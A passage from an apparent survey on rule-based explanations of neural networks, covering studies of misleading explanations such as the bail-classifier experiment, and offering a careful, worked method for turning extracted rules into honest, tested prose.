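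Meaningful names for the basic relations had more effect. Students who saw "mother" and "father" instead of "q1" and "q2" scored about 1.6 points higher on "grandfather" and 1.1 points higher on "great-grandparent", although only the difference on "grandfather" was significant. These students also saw a family tree instead of an abstract diagram, so some of the benefit may come from knowing how families work.

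Students who worked out the right name for p answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of seven, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Understanding the rule probably led to both the right name and the right answers, since asking students to think of a name before the questions did not generally raise their scores. Typical wrong names were too narrow, such as "grandson" for "grandparent", or too broad, such as "related" for "ancestor".

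The names "mother" and "father" were correct, so the experiment can't show what happens when a name is wrong. Someone who reads "crosswalk" in place of a neuron's number will probably answer questions using what they know about crosswalks, which helps if the neuron detects crosswalks but misleads them if it detects stripes.

Later work by members of the same group shows that learned rules can help or hinder people. In one experiment, people could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition a rule learner had produced. In another, people did worse with learned rules that fell outside certain limits on complexity than with no help.

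### Rules that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether accurate rules can lead people to trust a classifier they would otherwise reject. They used data on about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which features a classifier should and shouldn't use to predict who will flee or reoffend. Race and gender topped the students' list of features to leave out, while previous time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to include.

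The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the other two. One of its rules labelled African American men who don't pay rent as risky. They also produced three rule lists that imitated the classifier, and showed each student either one of these or the classifier's own rules. Of the original students, 41 took part and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it:

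| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the approved features only | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

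The groups had only about ten students each, and 9.1% and 88% fit one student out of 11 and eight out of nine. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments, but the exact percentages are much less certain. In their written reasons, students mostly cited the presence or absence of race and gender.

The imitations could leave out race and gender because other features carry some of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that fidelity can even be perfect if an acceptable feature exactly tracks an objectionable one, as area tracks radius in circular cell nuclei. Here fidelity was 98.2% on a test set of about 8,000 defendants, so the rules and the classifier gave different answers for roughly 140 people. If race or gender decided the classifier's answer for many of them, the rules were wrong in exactly the cases the students would have objected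 to.

The researchers had told all the students that the explanations were "only correlational, not causal". Despite this general warning, they evidently still took a feature's absence from the rules to mean that the classifier didn't use it. A more specific warning, such as "we did not allow these rules to mention race or gender", might work better, but the study didn't test one. Six other students could ask for different views of the classifier, including rules broken down by race and gender, and only one of them trusted it.

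The classifier was a readable rule set, so the researchers could show people what it actually did. Nobody has a rule set like that to compare against for a neural network, so anyone who publishes extracted rules should state which features the extractor could not use.

### Turning a clause into prose

A language model can turn a listing into fluent English in seconds, and the result can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose an extractor produced this clause for the scene classifier whose neurons 47 and 43 Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled "crosswalk" and "skyscraper":

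```
IF neuron 47 > 1.5 AND neuron 43 > 2.0   THEN street
```

A translation might read: "The network recognises a street because it sees a crosswalk and a skyscraper." This is short and sounds reasonable, but it omits both thresholds. It also turns one sufficient condition into a general account of streets, although the network may classify many other photographs as "street". It treats the labels as facts, even though neuron 43 was also active on most other pictures. The word "because" adds a causal claim that the listing doesn't contain.

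Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some reason to distrust a single translation. Boggust and colleagues rarely got the same prose description of a feature twice, and in the 2026 work on networks with planted rules, a language model's version of a decision tree changed from run to run. Those models had to infer a pattern from data, though, and rewording an existing clause should be easier. It is also easier to check.

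One way to check a translation is to give it, without the original clause, to another person or model and ask them to classify test cases. Randomly chosen cases are inefficient for this. If a clause has five independent conditions that each hold half the time, only one random case in 32 satisfies four particular conditions and fails the fifth, so 100 random cases would include about three that could show that the translation dropped the fifth condition. A better test set has one case that satisfies the whole clause and five that each fail only one condition, a different one each time. Including values just above, just below and exactly at each threshold also shows whether the translation changed "above 1.5" to "at least 1.5" or "about 2".

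This check can't detect an unjustified "because", since causal and non-causal versions of a sentence give the same classifications. A person has to check whether the evidence supports the causal wording.

Vague words for strength need the same care. Kliegr and colleagues cite a forensic standard in which "strong" evidence makes a hypothesis at least 1,000 times more likely relative to its alternative. Most people would probably call a rule that is right 95% of the time strong, although it may fall well short of that standard. People also make larger mistakes. Kliegr and colleagues report that people in one experiment predicted the output of a model with eight coefficients better than that of a model with two, but then recommend removing variables, which makes sense only if the result was the reverse.

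### From a clause to a tested sentence

The street clause can illustrate how much evidence each verb needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network labels 1,000 of 10,000 test photographs "street". The clause covers 620 photographs, and the network labels 589 of those "street".

| Wording | Evidence that supports it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| "is associated with" | How often the network gives the answer with and without the clause | "Street" for 589 of 620 covered photographs and 411 of 9,380 others |
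| "responds to" | New photographs, and edits that remove the named object | Removing the crosswalk takes neuron 47 below 1.5 in 78 of 100 photographs; removing plain road does so in 6 |
| "relies on" | Edits or interventions that change the answer | Removing the crosswalk changes the answer in 30 of 100 photographs; removing plain road does so in 2 |
| "because" | Interventions on the particular case and the proposed route | In one photograph, removing the crosswalk changes "street" to "car park", and restoring neuron 47 to its original value brings "street" back |

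"Responds to" describes only what activates the neuron, so the edits in the second row could give the same result even if neuron 47 had no effect on the rest of the network. The third row supports "the network relies on crosswalks in some photographs", but not "the network relies on neuron 47", because the crosswalk could affect the answer through other neurons. Supporting the claim about neuron 47 would require an intervention on that neuron alone.

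In the last row, restoring neuron 47 tests whether the crosswalk affected the answer through that neuron. If "street" had not come back, one could still say that the network gave this answer because of the crosswalk, but not that neuron 47 was responsible. Even a well-supported "because" explains only the network's behavior, so a network that predicts survival because a patient has asthma doesn't show that asthma protects anyone.

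With these results, an honest translation would be longer than the fluent one:

> When neurons 47 and 43 are both above their thresholds, the network usually answers "street" (589 of 620 test photographs). This rule covers 59% of the network's "street" answers, and the other 411 must have another explanation. Neuron 47 usually responds to crosswalks, but we haven't ruled out other striped surfaces. Removing the crosswalk changed the answer in 30 of 100 photographs. We don't know what neuron 43 responds to, and the label "skyscraper" is probably too narrow.

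The last step is to test the sentence on readers. One can ask them to apply it to new cases and count the correct answers, as Schmid and colleagues did with their logic programs. Lage and colleagues' results suggest including counterfactual questions, such as whether the network would still answer "street" if someone painted over the crosswalk. In this example it usually would, since the answer stayed the same in 70 of 100 photographs. People who had read only that the network recognises a street "because it sees a crosswalk and a skyscraper" would probably say it wouldn't.
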